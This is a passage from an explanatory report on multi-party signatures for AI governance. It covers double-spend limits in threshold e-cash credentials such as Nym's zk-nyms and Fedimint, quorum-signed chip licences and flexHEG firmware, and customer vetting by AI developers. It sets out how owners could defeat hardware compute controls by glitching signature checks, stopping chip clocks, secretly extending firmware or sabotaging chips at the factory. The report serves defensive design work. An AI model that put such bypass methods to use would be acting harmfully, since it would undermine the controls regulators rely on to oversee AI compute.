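The same bound appears in research on Byzantine faults. Fedimint, a project for community-run Bitcoin custody, explains that a party with such a fault may go offline or keep taking part maliciously. Protocols that let a group agree on a common list despite such faults typically need 3f + 1 members to tolerate f faulty ones. Issuing one wallet per entitlement needs slightly less than full agreement, because the authorities don't have to order requests. They only have to prevent two requests for the same entitlement from both reaching a quorum.

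A proof that signatures are unforgeable doesn't settle this. With a single signer, a blind signature scheme is usually called unforgeable if a user who completes k signing sessions cannot end up with k + 1 signatures. With several signers, what counts as one session is less clear, since different authorities may have answered different requests. Lehmann and colleagues note that cryptographers had not agreed on a definition for the threshold case before their work. Alice's two wallets aren't forgeries in any ordinary sense, because she collected a full quorum of signatures for each.

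If designers expect up to f corrupt authorities, the smallest number of signatures t that prevents forgery is f + 1. That threshold satisfies the overlap condition only if every authority has to sign, so designers need to choose t separately from f. Key generation also has to allow t and f to be set separately, and Breidenbach, Cachin and colleagues (2026) present a protocol that supports a wide range of values for both.

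### A shared ledger of entitlements

The authorities can avoid the overlap condition by keeping one ledger that they all read. Before asking for signatures, Alice posts her payment's identifier and a hash of her wallet request. Honest authorities sign only the first request posted for each payment. Only the corrupt authorities would sign a second request for the same payment, and they are fewer than t. A three-of-five threshold would then be safe even with two corrupt authorities. Alice could instead put the hash in the payment itself, so anyone who sees the payment also sees which request it covers.

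If the same five authorities also keep the ledger consistent, using a standard Byzantine fault-tolerant protocol, they can tolerate only one corrupt member. Protection against two would require a ledger run by a larger or more reliable group. The ledger doesn't have to be a public cryptocurrency. *Certified Byzantine Consensus with Confidential Quorum for a Bitcoin-derived Permissioned DLT* (Benedetti, De Sclavis and colleagues, 2023) adapts Bitcoin's software for a few trusted validators, who agree on each block and sign it with a threshold signature.

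Nym, the privacy company behind the threshold e-cash scheme, has part of this arrangement. It sells access to a network that hides who is communicating with whom. Customers pay with wallets called ticketbooks, and a group of validators on the company's Nyx blockchain issues them. According to Nym's *Nyx Blockchain*, a contract on the chain tracks the deposits that pay for ticketbooks, so every signer can confirm that a payment exists. Nym says each signer checks that a request is less than 48 hours old and that the amount matches the deposit, then signs the request and saves the answer in its own cache under the deposit's transaction hash.

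Each signer keeps that cache locally and clears it after a set time, so it needs another way to reject used deposits after that. Separate caches also don't stop a customer from sending different requests to different signers for the same deposit. Recording the request's hash on the chain beside the deposit would address both problems.

Honest customers can also get stuck. Suppose four of five signatures are required, and Alice's computer loses her secret number after three authorities have answered. Only two authorities can still sign a new request, so she can't use her payment until the others agree to cancel the first one. Her software should save the number before sending anything, and authorities should repeat an earlier answer on request. Nym tells developers that unresponsive signers are "a normal operating condition", and its software retries without paying the deposit again.

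Authorities that don't share a ledger can still find extra wallets later by comparing records. As long as f is less than t, every wallet has at least one honest signer, so the honest authorities' combined lists contain every wallet and will show any two different requests for one deposit. Nym's signers already keep similar lists. According to Nym's *Changelog*, each signer commits to the list of ticketbooks it has issued and then supplies the entries on request, so that the network can calculate its pay. Blind issuance prevents the authorities from cancelling only the extra wallet's coins, but they can refuse to issue Alice another wallet and wait for her current ones to expire.

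### One coin at many verifiers

For the second count, verifiers can check the spent record before granting service or report to it afterwards. If several authorities keep the record, online checking needs a quorum too. The verifier sends the coin's serial number to the authorities and waits for q of them to approve it. An honest authority approves each serial number only once. The earlier formula and overlap condition apply with q in place of t, even if the authorities use a different number for issuing. For example, if three of five authorities must approve, one corrupt authority can help Alice spend the same coin at two developers.

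In offline checking, a verifier consults only its own list at the time of payment. A wallet contains L serial numbers, and an honest verifier accepts each of them once. If m verifiers have not yet exchanged their lists, they can accept up to

m × L

coins from one wallet. Alice's 100 queries become 2,000 at 20 developers, or 4,000 if she also obtained a second wallet.

Exchanging lists more often has limited benefit. At the speed Rial and Piotrowska measured, one computer could prepare all 2,000 payments in about 70 seconds, so an hourly exchange would come far too late.

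Here m is the number of separate lists, so a developer with a thousand servers counts as one verifier if all the servers consult the same list. *ZK-Based Ticket System for Store Service Incentivization MVP* proposes this approach for Waku, a messaging network. Each company checks every ticket in real time against one list for all its servers and later redeems the tickets in batches through a contract on a blockchain.

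### Nym's resale problem

Nym's customers spend their tickets at gateways, the computers through which they enter the network. Nym's *Double Spend Protection* explains that the company chose offline checking so that customers can connect immediately, serial numbers don't fill up the blockchain, and gateways can run on cheaper machines, which more people can afford to operate.

The same page describes how a customer could abuse this by buying a $10 credential and selling copies to 100 people for $1 each. If every buyer uses a different gateway, no gateway has received the tickets before, so they all accept them. The seller makes a $90 profit. Each buyer could use the whole ticketbook, so the network could end up providing $1,000 worth of access for $10.

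Nym describes two defences. First, a gateway checks each ticket's serial number against its local list, rejects the ticket if the number is there, and otherwise adds the number. From time to time the gateway sends its numbers to the signers and receives an updated filter covering all the gateways. Second, the signers check the submitted tickets for repeats, use the tags to identify the customer responsible, and blacklist that customer. The signers then refuse the customer's next request for a credential and may keep the money deposited for it.

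The shared list is a Bloom filter, which takes less space than a list of the serial numbers. It starts as a long row of zeros. To record a serial number, the software hashes it in several ways and changes the digits at the resulting positions to ones. To look up a number, the software checks the same positions. If any digit is still zero, the number is definitely new. If all are ones, the number is probably in the list, although other numbers may have set those digits. The filter therefore always detects a recorded ticket, but it sometimes causes an honest customer's unused ticket to be rejected.

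Heiderich, Pirker and colleagues (2024), in *Audit-Report Nym Mobile & Desktop, VPN, Infra & Cryptography 07.2024*, found that Nym's filter was much too small. It had 250,000 bits, and each ticket set as many as 13 of them. After 40,000 tickets, it would have rejected about one in six unused tickets. The auditors estimated that 2,000 users would produce that many tickets in a month, but at their assumed 10 gigabytes per user and 100 megabytes per ticket, 400 users would be enough. They suggested 4 million bits, which would take half a megabyte and make false rejections extremely rare at 40,000 tickets.

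The audit also found that some tickets bypassed the filter. The gateway software had two routes for sending tickets to the signers, and only one checked the filter first. Tickets still awaiting verification took the other. The signers' software was supposed to contain the check as well, but the programmers had left only a note to add it later. Heiderich and colleagues also warned that two gateways could produce the same payment identifier because it didn't include the gateway's identity. Two uses of one coin would then have identical tags, and the signers could not work out who had spent it twice.

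The blacklist is a weak deterrent for Nym because a customer is identified only by a blockchain address, which anyone can create without an email or a name. The seller in the example can abandon a blacklisted address and create another. AI developers that vet their customers would have a stronger sanction, since a company can't replace a lost approval as quickly. These developers would also have to be more careful about false accusations. In September 2024, Nym released a fix for a problem listed in its changelog as "ticketbook false double spending".

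### Nym's system in 2026

Nym has a working system of spendable credentials with threshold issuance. According to Nym, the credentials, called zk-nyms, currently serve only as proof of payment for the company's own app, NymVPN. Nym's *Nyx Validator Rewards*, last updated in May 2026, says the network pays validators 1,000 of its tokens an hour, a third of which goes to those that sign credentials and monitor the network.

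Seventeen validators took part in the first key ceremony. Nym gives 10 as the "minimum viable quorum" in a guide from late 2024, but does not give a separate number of signatures for a ticketbook. If that number is also 10, any two quorums share at least three signers. That overlap would protect against two corrupt signers, but three could help a customer get two ticketbooks for one deposit if the signers relied only on their separate caches. Requiring 12 signatures would protect against five corrupt signers and still let the other 12 validators issue ticketbooks without them. Nym's September 2026 release contains five sets of fixes for a future key ceremony, which could change both numbers.

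Nym seems to have removed the shared filter. It records that in October 2024 the gateways stopped fetching the filter and the signers stopped supplying it, although the company's description of double-spending protection still includes it. API Evangelist's catalogue entry, *Nym Technologies Ecash API*, lists the filter as deprecated, with an error as its only response. Gateways can still ask the signers to verify a single ticket or redeem a batch, which may be what Diaz (2025) means by a "combination online/offline" approach. Without the filter, how long a resold ticketbook keeps working would depend on how quickly gateways submit tickets and whether they disconnect a customer when the signers reject a ticket.

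The signers are separate operators, but they run software from one company. In an audit of that software, Heiderich and colleagues rated six findings critical, and one allowed forgery despite the threshold. For some credentials, the software computed the base of the signature from the sum of the signed values, so credentials for (a, 0) and (0, a) had the same base. Averaging their signatures gave a valid signature on (a/2, a/2), which nobody had approved. Nym lists fixes for four critical issues from the audit in its November 2024 release.

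### Checking each payment together

Members of a Fedimint federation deposit bitcoin and receive electronic cash from a group of guardians. According to Fedimint, the guardians blindly sign each note with a threshold signature that anyone can check with one public key. They use a Byzantine agreement protocol to process transactions in a common order. When someone redeems a note, the honest guardians all record it as spent at the same point in that order, so a second attempt fails everywhere. A working federation therefore accepts each note only once, whereas unsynchronised lists could accept it m times.

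Fedimint estimates that agreement adds about one second to most payments. It gives three of four and five of seven as typical thresholds. These satisfy the overlap condition for one and two corrupt guardians respectively, which are also the numbers Fedimint says its software is designed to tolerate (m malicious guardians out of 3m + 1). A bare majority of four out of seven would not be enough if the guardians kept separate lists, because one corrupt guardian could approve the same note for two people.

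Many AI services could tolerate a one-second delay. A customer who waits 20 seconds for a long answer might not notice it, and a developer could check the first coin of a session online and the rest offline. But online checking also requires enough guardians to be reachable for every payment, so an outage that keeps a federation from agreeing would stop customers from spending coins they already hold. With offline checking, an outage among the authorities need not interrupt service for anyone who has a wallet.

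Joint checking also requires the authorities to store every serial number. *A Note on Notes* (Bowe and Miers, 2025) identifies this as a basic limit on anonymous cryptocurrencies, where every validator has to keep a list of spent coins that grows forever. At 48 bytes per serial number, a million customers who each spent 1,000 coins a month would add about 48 gigabytes a month. AI credentials could avoid permanent growth by expiring, since the authorities can delete a month's list once that month's coins are no longer valid. Nym's ticketbooks already expire, although each verifier has to check the date as well as the signature.

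### A verifier that never reports

The bound of m × L assumes that every verifier eventually reports, so that the authorities can find repeated coins and identify the customer. If a verifier stays silent, a coin spent once there and once elsewhere looks like a single use. With s silent verifiers, Alice can therefore spend her L coins a total of (s + 1) × L times without any repeat appearing in the record. A single silent verifier lets her make 200 queries instead of 100. These figures assume that silent verifiers still check their own lists for repeats, since a verifier that is helping Alice can accept the same coin any number of times.

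A verifier may fail to report because it gains from the extra business or because it has disappeared. In May 2026 Nym told its operators that Dutch authorities had seized WorkTitans, the operators' most popular hosting company for years, and that nodes in four countries were permanently lost. Any tickets that gateways there had accepted but not yet submitted would have been lost too. Nym's gateways also have less reason to report than a shop that deposits coins for money, since Nym still described rewards based on collected tickets as "upcoming" in September 2026.

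An honest authority can detect some of this. It can notice when a verifier sends nothing, especially if the rules require an hourly report even when there were no payments. The group can then stop paying that verifier or warn the developers whose models it hosts. In the payments that other verifiers report, the authority can still find repeated coins, invalid proofs and payments deposited twice. It can also check whether more coins have been deposited than issued.

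A verifier that hides only a few of its payments is much harder to notice. The authorities expect some coins never to come back, because customers lose them or let them expire. If customers normally leave 10% of their coins unspent, a verifier that hides 1% of its payments will barely change the number of missing coins.

Verifiers also have to send their reports to enough authorities. If one developer reports a coin to authorities 1 and 2, and another reports the same coin to authorities 3, 4 and 5, each authority sees the coin once, and nobody discovers the repeat unless the authorities compare lists. Rial and Piotrowska's bulletin board avoids this by showing every report to all the authorities. It must show them all the same reports, so it needs either a trusted operator or another agreement protocol. An honest authority that finds a repeat on the board can prove it to the others by pointing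 to the two payments, whose tags anyone can check.

The authorities can limit the damage by making each coin valid at only one developer. Instead of one wallet of 100 coins, Alice could get 20 wallets of five coins, one per developer, and each developer would need only its own spent record. A silent but otherwise honest developer could then accept no more than its five coins. But Alice would have to decide in advance where to make her queries, or ask the authorities to exchange unused coins, which requires them to check a shared record again.

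## Chip licences and rule updates signed by several parties

The most detailed proposals for putting AI compute under a quorum concern chip licences and the rules that chips would enforce, although nobody appears to have built such a system. Under offline licensing, a chip halts unless it has a licence from a regulator. The chip needs no network connection, so its owner can bring in the licence by any means, even to a data centre that is cut off from the internet. Each licence works on only one chip, and that chip can record that the licence has been used, so chips don't need a shared record of used licences.

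### A licence from one regulator

In Petrie's 2024 design, one regulator signs the licences, and the chip needs only new firmware, the low-level software that controls a device. When the chip starts up, it looks in its memory for an unused licence issued to it. It also checks that the licence's allowance of clock cycles is reasonable (not negative, for example) and that the signature matches the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware. If no licence passes, the chip reports an error and does no computing.

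If a licence passes, the chip permanently records the licence's number, adds the allowance to a meter and starts counting down. It halts when the meter reaches zero and checks for another licence. Recording the number at the start prevents an owner from cutting the power just before the meter reaches zero and using the same licence again. But it also means that an honest owner loses the rest of the allowance whenever the power fails.

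Petrie rates two hardware features as highly important. The first is secure boot with rollback protection, so the chip runs only firmware signed by its manufacturer and rejects versions older than a stored minimum. The second is memory that holds the chip's identity and the number of the last licence, and that the owner can't rewrite. Three more features would help: a way for the chip to prove which firmware it runs and which licences it has used, several meters that check one another, and a casing that reveals or resists tampering.

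Nvidia's documentation implies that its H100 chip has both essential features, but doesn't state how much secure memory is free. Petrie guesses that there may be tens or hundreds of unused bits, stored as tiny fuses that the chip can blow but not restore. If each licence used up one fuse, 100 fuses would last about two years with weekly licences. Longer licences would save fuses, but a regulator would have to wait longer for a chip to stop.

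Owners could also save up licences, because these licences count cycles and carry no date. A company that had collected 52 weekly licences could keep a chip running for a year after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie proposes that the regulator demand proof that the chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

Splitting the regulator's key among several regulators, as Petrie suggests, would not protect against theft of the manufacturer's key. The manufacturer signs the firmware, which contains the regulator's public key. Even if seven of ten regulators had to sign every licence, anyone who stole the manufacturer's key could install firmware that contains a different public key or skips the licence check.

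### Firmware that needs several signatures

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would apply the quorum to the firmware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure that holds an AI chip and a second, simpler chip called a guarantee processor. All data to or from the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can check it against a set of rules. If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a mechanism that wipes the secret keys and can destroy the AI chip by blowing fuses. The design would be open source so that rival countries could inspect it.

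The rules could limit how much computing goes into one model or require a safety test during training. Since nobody can foresee every rule that will be needed, the guarantee processor has to accept updates, and whoever can sign an update controls the chip. The signer could be the chip's owner, one government or a quorum of states.

Petrie and Aarne (2025) give a short algorithm for checking the quorum in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. The device holds a list of authorised signers with their public keys, and a threshold k. It hashes the new firmware, then goes through the submitted signatures one at a time, skipping any from a signer who isn't on the list or has already been counted. If a signature is valid under the signer's public key, the device adds that signer to the count. It accepts the update as soon as the count reaches k.

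Suppose the authorised signers are A, B, C, D and E, and k is 3. Someone submits two valid signatures from A, one from a stranger, an invalid one in B's name, and then valid ones from B and C.

| Signature | What the device does | Count |
|---|---|---|
| A, valid | Counts it | 1 |
| A again | Skips it as a duplicate | 1 |
| Stranger | Skips it as unauthorised | 1 |
| B, false | Rejects it | 1 |
| B, valid | Counts it | 2 |
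| C, valid | Counts it and accepts the update | 3 |

The false signature doesn't prevent B's real one from counting, because the device adds a name only after a successful check. Otherwise anyone could cancel B's vote by submitting an invalid signature in B's name. The device recognises duplicates by name, though, so a party that registered one key under two names would get two votes. The algorithm also doesn't check whether the firmware is new, so an old version with three genuine signatures would pass unless the device also has rollback protection.

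An update can change the list of signers or the number k. This is useful when a signer loses a key or a new country joins, but it also lets a quorum make its power permanent. A, B and C could sign an update that removes D and E, and from then on the device would reject their signatures. An attacker who controlled three keys for one day could lock out everybody else in the same way.

Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures for some changes than for others. Replacing the whole system might take a supermajority, while adjusting a number within a fixed range might take a smaller majority. The lower requirement is safe only if it applies to files that contain nothing but numbers, because a file that can contain program code can also rewrite the rules for signing. Designers could make some limits impossible to change, but then nobody could repair a flaw in them.

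*Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, adds a limit of this kind to offline licences. A group of representatives could share the key that signs each licence's budget and expiry date, while the hardware caps what any licence can grant. A corrupt quorum could then renew a licence for the wrong company, but it couldn't grant an unlimited budget.

### Counted signatures or one shared key

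Petrie and Aarne's device counts separate signatures, although the signers could share one threshold key instead. A shared key would make it easier to exclude a corrupt signer, because with separate signatures each chip's list of accepted signers changes only when that chip installs an update. An owner who profits from the corrupt signer would have little reason to install that update promptly.

In most other respects, counted signatures suit this case better, since there are few signers and nothing to hide from them. The same keys can also serve several thresholds. For example, the device can require all five signatures for a new rule and three for a minor change. With shared keys, each threshold needs its own key and set of shares.

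Chips may also stay in use long enough for quantum computers to break today's common signature schemes. Petrie and Aarne recommend signatures that can withstand quantum computers, and a device can check several of these and count the valid ones. Signatures under ML-DSA, a US standard for quantum-resistant signatures, take about 2.4 to 4.6 kilobytes each. Five would take at most about 23 kilobytes, which is small compared with a firmware file. Threshold versions of these schemes are newer and have had less testing.

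### Three months at a time

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, apply this to an agreement among states. A small group of major states or blocs, called approvers, would each have a public key in every guarantee processor. Their basic scheme has three rules:

- All the approvers must sign a change to the firmware.
- Each update expires after a period written into it, such as three months, and the chip locks if its owner hasn't installed a new one.
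- A fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, can extend the life of the current update.

Updates expire because an owner would otherwise ignore any inconvenient new rule. Early versions might last only a month, so that the approvers could quickly correct mistakes. The expiry period also sets how long a state can legally keep using the old rules after its rivals have accepted the new ones. Petrie and Aarne describe a way to shorten this delay: each chip needs frequent licences, and each licence specifies the oldest firmware version it will work with.

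The approvers all have to agree because a majority could otherwise write rules against one of them, for example by slowing down a type of chip that mainly one country uses. Aarne and Petrie expect that major states would refuse to join a voting system unless they had enough votes to block a change. That takes n − k + 1 of the n votes, just as it does to block issuance. (They write n − k, which is one too few. If three of five votes can pass a rule, a state with two votes can't stop the other three.)

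Unanimity protects each state but makes new restrictions difficult. The approver least worried about a danger decides whether the group acts on it, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who isn't worried at all. A lost key would be worse than a disagreement, because if one approver's key is destroyed, the group can't pass any update, including one to replace the key, unless the designers have provided another route.

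### Deadlock and secret extensions

If the approvers can't agree on the next update and have no way to extend the current one, every chip in the agreement locks when the three months run out. Any approver could then demand concessions in return for a signature. Aarne and Petrie describe a particularly dangerous case, in which a state finds a way around the controls on its own chips and then refuses to sign anything, so that its rivals' chips stop while its own keep running.

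Extensions reduce this danger but create another. If all the approvers sign a stricter update after learning of a new risk, one of them could still secretly extend the old version and run it in some of its data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer update existed.

The number of signatures needed for an extension decides which danger is greater. The table assumes five approvers.

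| Signatures needed to extend | Approvers who can force a shutdown by refusing | Approvers who can secretly extend the old rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

The last two columns always add up to six, so making one attack harder makes the other easier. Requiring a majority is the natural compromise. With five approvers, it withstands either attack by two dishonest approvers, and with three, it withstands either attack by one. Aarne and Petrie point out that if there are only three blocs, two of them can still collude against the third.

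Majority extensions don't fully solve deadlock either, because they only keep the chips running under the old rules, and a single approver can still veto any change. If researchers found a security flaw in the firmware, one state could refuse to sign the repair while the others extended the faulty version every three months.

To disable only a rival's chips, the approvers would have to extend the firmware on their own chips and withhold the extension from the rival. This is easy if each extension works only on particular chips, as Petrie's licences do. If an extension works on every chip, the rival needs only one leaked copy. Extensions of this kind therefore make it harder for states to disable each other's chips, but they also keep smuggled chips running.

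Aarne and Petrie suggest two technical defences against secret extensions, besides requiring more signatures. Chips could prove to foreign inspectors which firmware they run, and rollback protection would stop the chips from returning to the old version afterwards. A state could get around these defences by claiming that some chips were lost in transit and running them in a secret data centre.

The other defence is to keep each approver's signing key inside its own guarantee processor. The processor would put a serial number or a time on everything it signed and keep a record of what it had signed before. For example, if it had already signed update 18, it would not sign an extension of update 17 that conflicted with update 18. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

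Gaps in the serial numbers could also show the other approvers that a state had signed something they hadn't seen, for example if its public signatures went from number 40 to number 42. But they might not find out for three months, and the state could say that number 41 was a test. Backups are a more serious problem. A state would want a spare copy of its key, since losing the only one could block rule updates for everybody, but two devices with the same key could sign conflicting documents because neither would have a record of what the other had signed. The state would also physically hold the device meant to restrain it.

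A less drastic response to expiry would lower the stakes. Chips could fall back on permanent basic rules that allowed small computations, or models the approvers had already declared safe, but not large training runs. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a bill of rights and consider it too difficult for early versions.

For ordinary operating licences, they suggest requiring a signature from only one of several major states. Chips would then stop working only if all those states refused to sign. This protects well against political abuse but poorly against smuggling, because a smuggler needs only one friendly government.

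### The processor that counts the signatures

All these rules depend on the guarantee processor. If its owner can make it accept a false signature, or can bypass it to connect the AI chip to the outside world, requiring 50 signatures on the firmware adds no protection over requiring one.

Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack on secure boot, in which the attacker replaces the firmware and briefly disturbs the chip's power supply just as the chip checks the signature. On an unprotected chip, the disturbance can turn a failed check into a successful one. Designers can make this harder by repeating the check and comparing the results. An owner might also make the meter count too slowly, or disable the part that halts the chip. If updates have expiry dates, the owner could stop the chip's clock so that an update never expires.

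How much a bypass matters depends on how many chips it works on. If bypassing each chip takes a specialist several days in a laboratory, an attacker will struggle to unlock the thousands needed for a large training run, but a software flaw might unlock them all at once. To steal a model, an attacker may need to compromise only one chip that holds an unencrypted copy.

Some chips could be sabotaged before they leave the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors take apart one chip in every thousand, chosen at random. If a manufacturer included 1,000 sabotaged chips, the inspectors would have about a 63% chance of picking at least one. With 100 sabotaged chips, the chance is only about 10%. The method therefore protects better against a secret supercomputer than against the theft of a model, which would take fewer sabotaged chips.

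Another option is to use several guarantee processors from different manufacturers. Petrie and Aarne suggest that three processors could run the same instructions and vote on what to do. Aarne and Petrie describe a version for two rival blocs, in which each bloc makes one processor and the device locks if the two disagree. The stated drawback of using several processors is that a single compromised one could sabotage the chip. The table shows when this happens, assuming an attacker has an independent 5% chance of controlling each processor.

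| Arrangement | Chance that the attacker can approve forbidden work | Chance that the attacker can stop the chip |
|---|---|---|
| One processor | 5% | 5% |
| Two that must agree | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Requiring two processors to agree makes a device much harder to bypass but nearly twice as easy to sabotage. A majority vote among three helps against both attacks, provided that the device keeps running when one processor is outvoted. A component still has to count the votes, and an attacker who controls it doesn't need to control any of the processors. Aarne and Petrie recognise that both blocs would have to trust the enclosure around this component, and suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

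*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a successor to the firmware design, with thousands of independent security blocks in each chip. A sophisticated physical attack on the firmware version might need to defeat only one component, and the extra blocks would make such attacks more laborious. They would not help if they all contained the same design error. They also would not help if someone stole the key that signs the licences, so the chip would still benefit from a quorum of issuers.

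Inspectors could also avoid relying on a processor inside the machine. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording hashes of the data that enters and leaves a cluster, using equipment such as passive splitters on its optical cables. It estimates that a cluster of 100,000 chips producing 200 million tokens a second would send out about 40 gigabytes a second, which existing hardware can handle. The proposal is still conceptual, and such a record would help expose a violation afterwards rather than stop the chip.

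Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rival states to estimate when cheating would pay. They give continued cooperation a value of 1. If a state cheats, a race begins, which ends in catastrophe for both with probability p. Otherwise the cheat wins with probability w and gains a prize worth U, and the loser gets nothing. Cooperation is the better choice if

U × (1 − p) × w < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as cooperating and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a state should cheat only if its chance of winning exceeds 74%. Under an agreement that only detects violations, the other side can respond quickly, so the cheater's chance of winning may stay close to 50%. Under enforced rules, a state that secretly defeats its guarantee processors gains a bigger advantage because its rivals' chips remain restricted. Enforcement therefore makes cheating harder but more rewarding. The model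 assumes that losing to a rival is as bad as a catastrophe, and Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a more realistic assumption could make cheating more tempting.

### Hardware and law in late 2026

In 2024, Petrie estimated that a chip maker could produce a working demonstration of the licensing firmware in three months and a sturdier version in six. There is no public sign that any chip maker has put one into use. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point to a similar commercial product, Intel On Demand, through which Intel sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its chips. Intel alone issues those licences, and O'Gara and colleagues list licences issued by several parties as a subject for further research.

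FlexHEGs are further from deployment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 survey, classes them as needing research and development. It notes that chips can already prove to cloud customers what software they are running, but finds a substantial, though narrowing, gap between this and a system that could resist a government with physical access. Secure enclosures exist for smaller devices. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four products with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US security standard, and no one had publicly broken any of them. An enclosure for AI chips would also have to let out far more heat.

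Older chips would remain a problem even after a successful launch. Petrie and Aarne estimated that chips with built-in guarantee hardware would displace others in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work, or between 2030 and 2034 if one started now. Equipment added to existing chips could arrive sooner but would be easier to remove. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, also treats old hardware as a main difficulty and notes that people can already run smaller models on ordinary computers.

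The US Congress has concentrated on where chips are. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a security mechanism that can reveal whether someone has diverted them to a forbidden destination. Periodic visits by auditors can count as such a mechanism under the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The commerce secretary would have up to a year after the law took effect to impose the requirement. The passages Rehman quotes do not require chips to stop working without a licence, and they do not mention licences signed by several parties.

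In November the bill was one of three chip-security bills that might become part of the annual defence act, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association had called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. Nvidia already offers customers a tool called Fleet Intelligence for monitoring chips across data centres. If Congress passes the bill, chip makers may develop some of the parts that licences would need, such as keys that identify a chip reliably, but they could also comply without developing those parts.

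### What a count of computation measures

Counting clock cycles is enough to switch a chip on or off, but a rule about dangerous models needs a measure closer to what a model can do. Many proposals use the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities.

Petrie and Aarne show how guarantee processors could count operations across many chips. Adding up totals would count some work twice. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which does 1,000 more and sends it back with a total of 3,000. If the first chip added that total to its own 2,000, it would get 5,000 instead of 3,000. Each guarantee processor therefore keeps a separate figure for every chip that contributed and sends the whole list with the data. When it receives a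 list, it keeps the higher figure for each chip. For a million chips, the list would take about 30 megabytes.

A developer could still hide earlier work by saving a half-trained model and reloading it as if it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could inspect incoming data, or the system could delay admitting it. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay between runs, reaching 10²⁷ would take at least 30 months.

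Even a perfect count of operations would be a poor guide to capability if developers learned to do more with fewer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, gives strong evidence that they have. Kaplan writes that better algorithms have contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A chip that perfectly enforced a limit of 10²⁶ would have allowed all of those training runs.

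In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commenter backslashN concluded that this is bad news for international agreements based on monitoring compute, because groups too small to attract attention may soon be able to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan's statement covers most of the models and that the strongest may have used more compute. A limit would therefore still have some value, but it would have to fall as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two thirds each year, after two years a limit of 10²⁶ would permit what had once required 9 × 10²⁶. Under the states' scheme, every approver would have to sign each reduction, including any that was about to benefit from the old limit.

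Kaplan discusses a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on this measure and pause at each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss reflects gains from better algorithms as well as more computation, but not gains from the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as writing code. A developer could therefore stay within a limit on loss and still make a model much more capable.

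A limit on loss is also harder for a chip to enforce. *Resourced Authority* argues that a licence's budget has to be in units that hardware can meter, such as operations, tokens or running time. To check a limit on loss, a guarantee processor would have to identify which calculation was the test and verify that the developer had used the agreed text and a true copy of the model.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, keep compute as the measure but look at what developers use it for. Each company would log its chip-hours by type of work and disclose the share that goes to making models more capable. In their example, pacing reduces this share from 66% to 20%, while serving customers takes 51%. They believe thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. The measure doesn't depend on how many operations a dangerous model needs,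 but auditors have to judge what each job was for, which a clock-cycle meter doesn't record.

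## Access credentials issued jointly by several AI developers

Developers that sell access to restricted models must judge what each customer will do with them, and each developer currently does this alone. A joint credential would let several developers share the decision, and the customer could then use that credential with all of them.

### How developers vet customers now

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of access for security work that OpenAI offered in May 2026. In one example, a user asks for working attack code for a published software flaw. The ordinary version of GPT-5.5 refuses, while the version for vetted defenders writes the code. When the user asks to try the code on a live website, the version for vetted defenders also refuses, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber complies. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to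 refuse less, not to be more capable, so the vetting determines which requests the model will accept.

Individual applicants must pass a government ID check and other identity checks. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that since September 1, 2026 they also need a login key stored in a physical device, and members without one return to the standard level. Organisations could instead attest that their own login system resists phishing, which leaves each organisation to control who uses its access.

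In April, OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos only to selected partners, who used it for defence. Some approvals cover a whole institution. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO, which gets access through its communications agency, has used up to 300 billion tokens in a month.

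OpenAI's description of the programme doesn't mention accepting another developer's approval, and no leading developer appears to have announced that it does so. The US government's June 2026 list of approved customers came closest to shared approval, since it applied to more than one company. Existing login standards would not make sharing approvals easy. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) found that OAuth, a common standard for giving software limited access to an account, works well for AI agents inside one organisation's systems but may fall short across several organisations.

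### What developers tell one another about abuse

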